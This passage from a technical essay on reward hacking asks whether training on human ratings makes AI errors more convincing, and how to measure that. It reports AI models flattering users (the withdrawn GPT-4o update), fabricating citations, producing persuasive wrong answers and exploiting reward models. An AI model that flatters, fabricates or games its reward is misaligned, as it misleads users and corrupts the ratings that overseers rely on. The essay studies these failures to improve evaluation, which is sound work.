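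Some of these preferences may still have come from human ratings. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data contained jargon, annotators picked it 54.4 percent of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5 percent. A reward model can turn a slight tendency in its training data into a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost.

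They did not train a policy on these rewards, and they measured preferences rather than judgments of correctness. The people who judged the flattering answers chose them about half of the time, while AI judges chose them roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. But these people were reading flattery meant for someone else, and a person who receives the flattery might react differently.

Citations can also make an answer look better than it is, because readers who don't look up a fake reference may take it for a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested open models on 900 questions, comparing their base versions with post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and satisfy preferences. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent in the base versions to 56.7 percent in the post-trained ones. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in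 the post-trained versions but not in the three original base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. In a further test, asking for citations had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer.

The author registered the study's predictions in advance, and an important one failed. If rewards had taught models to fabricate, fabrication should have risen most on the questions that most encouraged it, but it did not. The author concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause. Post-trained models follow instructions better, so they may supply references because a prompt asks for them, fabricating them if necessary.

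No people judged these answers. A preference model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, favored the post-trained versions' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more. This makes it plausible that a hurried rater would reward fake citations, but it doesn't show how often raters check references.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

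The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch, including those of behavior, were also generally positive. The small number of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions.

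The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they relied on the same kind of rating. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on all three. Unlike an audit of ordinary outputs, the tests used outputs from the optimized policy, but their only measure of quality was users' approval. The expert testers instead judged the same model against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

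The episode is a realistic example of training on ratings going wrong, but it doesn't show how large the effect was, because OpenAI published no error rates for users before and after the update. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory and fresher data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Flattery is harder to score than a wrong answer to a factual question, because a user may reasonably value encouragement.

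### Comparisons between generations of models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. Early models often failed to give any usable answer. Later models fine-tuned to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also more wrong answers that looked plausible.

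In a separate study, people labeled model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as difficult. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. The paper's main results group these mistakes by question difficulty, not by model, so they don't show that people overlook a larger share of a newer model's errors.

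Even if they did, optimization for ratings might not be the reason, because a change in ability also changes which questions a model gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly on harder questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. Suppose people accept 10 percent of wrong answers to easy questions and 50 percent of wrong answers to hard ones. An older model gets 40 easy and 60 hard questions wrong, and a newer one gets 40 easy and 10 hard ones wrong. The false acceptance rate falls from 34 to 18 percent, although no answer has become less convincing. If the newer model had instead improved mainly on easy questions, getting 5 easy and 45 hard ones wrong, the rate would have risen to 46 percent.

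The false acceptance rate also depends on how researchers count non-answers. Suppose an older model responds to 100 questions with 20 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 non-answers, while a newer model gives 40 correct answers, 50 wrong ones and 10 non-answers. People accept 40 percent of the wrong answers from either model and none of the non-answers. If only wrong answers count as errors, the false acceptance rate is 40 percent for both models. If non-answers count too, it is 10 percent for the older model and 33 percent for the newer one.

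Zhou and colleagues partly address the problem of changing ability by comparing nine pairs of models with the same pretraining that differed only in later fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. But six of the pairs were BLOOM models, which were fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks without human ratings, so training on ratings is not necessary for this change. Zhou and colleagues do note that training on ratings has usually penalized answers that hedge. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) attributes hallucinations more generally to training objectives and evaluations. When a test gives credit only for correct answers, a model can earn points by guessing but not by admitting ignorance.

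### What the designs add together

The studies differ most in whether anyone intended persuasion and whether they measured how accurately people judged:

| Evidence | Judges | What optimization favored | Persuasion intended | Accuracy of human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People and language models | Arguments that win over a judge | Yes | Measured, but only after selection |
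| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness only | People | Correct solutions | No | Measured before and after |
| Kirchner and colleagues, helpful role | People | Correct solutions that convince a verifier | Yes, of correct solutions | Measured before and after |
| Wei and colleagues | Simulated juror | Change in belief | Yes | Not measured |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | People | Persuasive arguments | Yes | Not measured |
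| OpenAI | Users | User approval, among other signals | No | Not measured |

None of these designs combines human judges, a reward based on their approval, no intention to persuade, and a comparison of false acceptance before and after training. So they can't replace the disputed question-answering result or show how large the effect typically is.

They do help to explain when it should occur. When there was only one adviser, selecting for persuasiveness made wrong answers relatively more convincing, even though it could not change which answers the adviser defended. Adding an opponent with verifiable quotations reversed the effect on the judge's accuracy. In the math experiment, a reward that combined known answers with a verifier's approval kept solutions about as easy for people to judge as before. The judges were imperfect in all three cases, but the result depended on whether a wrong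 output could earn as much approval as a correct one and whether the procedure exposed the difference.

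## How to test for independence on optimized outputs

A direct test measures how often raters accept wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, on both the base policy's outputs and the optimized policy's. If the two rates match on the base policy's outputs but differ on the optimized policy's, independence held before optimization and failed after it. Among the human studies, Wen and colleagues came closest to this test, but they reported only false acceptance separately.

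Researchers would draw several outputs per question from each policy and get a gold label for each output. Raters whose verdicts weren't used in training would then judge the outputs without knowing which policy wrote them. Each rater should see both policies' outputs in mixed order, so that practice or fatigue isn't mistaken for an effect of training. No rater should see the same question twice. The raters need the same time and information as raters have in the process under study, and the policies need enough information to answer the questions.

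Repeating the comparison at several stages of training helps researchers interpret a rise in false acceptance. If accuracy is rising too, the policy may only be making fewer obvious mistakes. If accuracy is flat or falling, the ratings are probably becoming less trustworthy. Researchers should also repeat the training itself, because even thousands of rated outputs from one run don't show what another run would produce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* treats each run as a single observation and notes that, with five pairs of runs, its exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.031 even if all five agree.

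A third set of outputs, the base policy's top-rated ones, would show how much of the effect comes from selection alone. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a study in which training a model against an AI judge inflated the model's ratings. Best-of-n sampling reproduced the inflation without training.

### Comparing outputs within each question

Pooling easy and hard questions can create dependence or hide it. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of easy questions right and 20 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Most right outputs then answer easy questions and most wrong outputs answer hard ones. Here are two invented groups of raters:

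| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, right outputs | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Group A, wrong outputs | 10% | 40% | 34% |
| Group B, right outputs | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| Group B, wrong outputs | 5% | 20% | 17% |

Group A's errors are independent of correctness at each level of difficulty, but when the levels are pooled, its error rates on right and wrong outputs differ by a factor of two. Group B errs at least twice as often on right outputs as on wrong ones at each level, but its pooled rates are identical.

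The remedy is to compare right and wrong outputs for the same question and average the differences, giving each question the same weight for both policies. A question contributes only if a policy gives both right and wrong answers to it, so the design needs several outputs per question.

### Changed outputs or changed raters

If raters judge a mixed set of outputs blind, a rise in false acceptance has to come from the outputs. But in ordinary use, raters mostly see the current model's outputs, and their habits may change. For example, they may check an answer less carefully after reading a hundred fluent, well-supported ones.

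Two panels of raters, assigned at random, can separate these effects. One panel works mainly on base outputs and the other mainly on optimized outputs, but each also judges a random sample from the other policy. The false acceptance rates might be:

| | Panel used to base outputs | Panel used to optimized outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong base outputs | 30% | 33% |
| Wrong optimized outputs | 44% | 48% |

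The total rise is 18 percentage points, from 30 to 48. Let A₀₀ be the rate in the top left cell, A₀₁ top right, A₁₀ bottom left and A₁₁ bottom right. The rise then splits into

- changed outputs: ½[(A₁₀ − A₀₀) + (A₁₁ − A₀₁)] = ½(14 + 15) = 14.5 points
- changed raters: ½[(A₀₁ − A₀₀) + (A₁₁ − A₁₀)] = ½(3 + 4) = 3.5 points.

The panels should also judge right outputs. A panel that has only become more lenient will also reject fewer of these, but a panel that has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones may not.

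### Questions that both policies get wrong

The part due to changed outputs may arise because the optimized policy fails on different questions, or because it gives more convincing wrong answers to the same ones. Wen and colleagues removed the first possibility by computing false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong.

But this restriction leaves out the questions that only one policy gets wrong, which are the ones where training changed the result. Suppose an optimized policy gets 40 questions wrong. The base policy also gets 30 of these wrong, and raters accept 40 percent of the optimized policy's answers to them. On the other 10, which the base policy answers correctly, raters accept 80 percent of the optimized policy's answers. The restricted rate is 40 percent, but the rate over all the optimized policy's wrong answers is 50 percent.

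The restricted set also contains only wrong outputs, so it cannot test independence by itself. Researchers also need to compare false rejection rates on questions that both policies get right. In addition, questions that both policies get wrong tend to be harder than average, and raters may behave differently on them.

### Rating the same output more than once

A single verdict per output cannot show whether an error would recur. Two verdicts from different raters can. If e is the chance that a rater accepts a particular wrong output, and ē is its average, then

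Var(e) = (share of wrong outputs that both raters accept) − ē².

The variance is zero if all errors are redrawn and every wrong output is equally likely to mislead. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the wrong answers were convincing and ē was 0.36, two raters would both accept 16.2 percent of the wrong answers. Without persistent errors, they would both accept 13.0 percent.

Detecting that small difference with 80 percent power takes about 400 wrong outputs rated twice each, or roughly 60 rated five times each. The second plan needs 300 verdicts instead of 800 because five raters form ten pairs to compare on each output. Some of the agreement may arise because the questions are confusing. Comparing verdicts on two different wrong outputs to the same question shows how much.

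For estimating the average error rate, however, repeated ratings are inefficient. With N verdicts in total and k per output, the variance of the estimate is

[k·Var(e) + E[e(1 − e)]] / N,

which is smallest when k = 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a matching result for translation: rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that fewer items with more ratings each can make comparisons between models more reproducible. That paper studies measures that take account of how responses to an item vary, so the best plan depends on what researchers want to measure. A reasonable compromise here is one verdict on most outputs and five on a random subset.

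### How many outputs the test needs

To detect a change in false acceptance from p₁ to p₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, a study needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

wrong outputs from each policy, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The table also covers two other aims:

| Aim | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 48% | 115 wrong outputs per policy |
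| Detect a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 35% | 1,375 wrong outputs per policy |
| Detect an 18-point change in the gap between false acceptance and false rejection | 215 wrong and 215 right outputs per policy |
| Show that the two rates on the base policy, both about 30%, are within 5 points of each other | 1,440 wrong and 1,440 right outputs |

The first row is close to the coding result of Wen and colleagues, who had roughly 100 such questions per setup. That was enough to find a big effect but would usually have missed a small one. The last row gives the sample size needed to show that independence approximately holds on ordinary outputs. A small study that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because it could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

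Evaluators in that study spent about nine minutes per program. At that rate, judging 2,750 wrong programs would take some 420 hours, compared with 150 hours for the entire original human study. Wrong outputs also become harder to find as models improve. If a policy is right 95 percent of the time, researchers must get gold labels for 27,500 of its outputs to find 1,375 wrong ones.

These sample sizes assume that verdicts are independent. They are not independent if each rater judges many outputs and some raters are more lenient than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset. Giving every rater outputs from both policies cancels much of this variation, because a lenient rater is lenient toward both.

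### Why reweighting old ratings is a poor substitute

A developer who already has ratings of base outputs might reweight them instead of collecting new ones, a method called importance sampling. In principle, weighting each rating by π(y)/π₀(y) makes their average match the average rating under the optimized policy. The method works badly when a few outputs carry most of the weight.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate the loss to chi-squared divergence. N weighted samples carry about as much information as N/(1 + χ²) samples from the new distribution. If optimization shifts a Gaussian by m standard deviations without changing its spread, 1 + χ² equals exp(m²) and the KL divergence is m²/2, so the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of exp(2·KL). For the optimized policy in the first Gaussian example, 2.5 nats from the base, that factor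 is e⁵, or about 148. Ten thousand base ratings therefore carry about as much information as 67 ratings of the optimized policy's outputs. If 30 percent of those outputs were wrong, the study would have the equivalent of 20 wrong outputs. Detecting even a rise from 30 to 48 percent requires 115.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimation requires a sample of roughly exp(KL), which is only about 12 at 2.5 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that this result looks more favorable because their analysis averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the influence of rare, large ones. The requirement based on the variance of the weights is never smaller and can be larger by any factor. Reweighting can therefore work at 2.5 nats, but it wastes most of the data.

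Further from the base policy, it fails on either measure. At 10 nats, exp(KL) is already about 22,000. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared policies at 50 to 200 nats, where exp(KL) is at least about 5 × 10²¹.

Reweighting also cannot recover rare outputs that are missing from the old sample, and the weights on the other outputs may look normal even when these are missing. The tail audit by Gui and colleagues has the same limitation.

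### When the gold labels are wrong

The hardest part of the study is identifying the wrong outputs. People use ratings most on tasks that are hard to check, and experts make mistakes on those tasks too.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine questions on which a grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 cases were the model's mistakes. The others came from faulty questions, incorrect reference solutions and graders that marked right answers wrong. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution had the same value in a different form, √6·P/18.

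Such mistakes can look like the effect that the study is meant to detect. Suppose raters accept 30 percent of wrong outputs and 80 percent of right ones from either policy, and 5 percent of right outputs are mislabeled as wrong in the gold data. If the base policy is right half of the time and the optimized policy is right 90 percent of the time, their apparent false acceptance rates are 32 percent and 46 percent. The true rate is 30 percent for both policies. The optimized policy's apparent rate is higher because 31 percent of its outputs labeled wrong are actually right.

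Restricting the comparison to questions that both policies get wrong can make this problem worse, because questions with incorrect reference answers will usually pass the filter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image recognition, where selecting images that models fail on also selects images with wrong labels. The paper estimates that about 36 percent of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of such images, are mislabeled.

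A second check on a random sample of gold labels allows a correction. If a share c of the outputs labeled wrong are actually right, and raters accept right outputs at rate a, then

true false acceptance = (apparent rate − c·a) / (1 − c).

In the example above, this gives (0.46 − 0.31 × 0.80)/0.69, or about 30 percent. The checker also makes mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested its annotator on images with known labels, and the annotator called 29 percent of the wrong labels correct. Correcting for this raised the ImageNet-Hard estimate to 44 percent. But the 29 percent comes from only 14 wrong labels, so the annotator's true error rate on wrong labels could be from about 8 to 58 percent.

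The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If an output misleads both the expert and the rater, the study counts the output as right and the rater's acceptance of it as correct. Optimization that produces more of these outputs will seem to improve accuracy without changing raters' error rates. No correction based on the same experts' judgments can detect this.

Combining different kinds of evidence offers some protection. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for errors in 237 physics solutions, and language models searched separately by debating the solutions. Adjudicators then combined the findings without knowing the source of each. Researchers also need to decide what "wrong" means. In the study's final labels, 24 of the 154 solutions with a right answer contained faulty reasoning. A rater who rejects one of those makes an error if quality means the final answer,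 but not if it means the whole argument.

Researchers should settle the labeling rules before they see how the policies compare. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of suspect programs that the audit confirmed as wrong fell from 69 percent to 60 percent and then to 48 percent as the author revised the rules. The author had arranged that each added exception could only lower the share, so the revisions could not exaggerate the problem.

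### Collecting new ratings during training

Developers can also retrain the reward model on ratings of the optimized policy's outputs, then optimize again and repeat. This can correct mistakes that the reward model makes but human raters don't. Most of the evidence that this works comes from simulations in which the ratings contain no human error.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and training the policy against much smaller reward models. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each round, but gains faded after about three, and some over-optimization remained after four. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was safest, because a policy that had over-optimized was hard to recover.

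In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from flawed hand-written rewards, including the traffic reward that led cars to block on-ramps. In each round, they used preferences between the optimized policy's behavior and a reference policy's behavior to learn a correction to the reward. This took fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free preferences. Although their simulated preferences came from the true reward, optimizing the repaired insulin reward for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the results worse.

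Retraining on known faults doesn't prevent new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling model using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. Its replies grew formulaic, and about 60 percent of them eventually began with "Okay". The researchers then added about 15,000 pairs contrasting such habits with better replies to the original 30,000 or so examples, and retrained the reward model. The counseling model exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, which didn't show which faults the retraining had fixed or left. Language models had identified the bad habits, so the experiment doesn't show what new ratings from psychologists would have achieved.

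New ratings cannot fix errors that raters make persistently, and they can even make the reward model a worse guide to quality. The raters in the earlier example accept 64 percent of right answers, 30 percent of plain mistakes and 90 percent of convincing ones. A reward model that cannot tell the two kinds of mistake apart scores every wrong answer at 0.36 and every right one at 0.64, so it ranks right answers above wrong ones. After enough ratings of optimized outputs, it learns to score convincing mistakes at 0.90. It then predicts the raters' judgments more accurately, but it ranks convincing mistakes above right answers. Developers can detect this change only if they also get gold labels for some of the newly rated outputs in each round.
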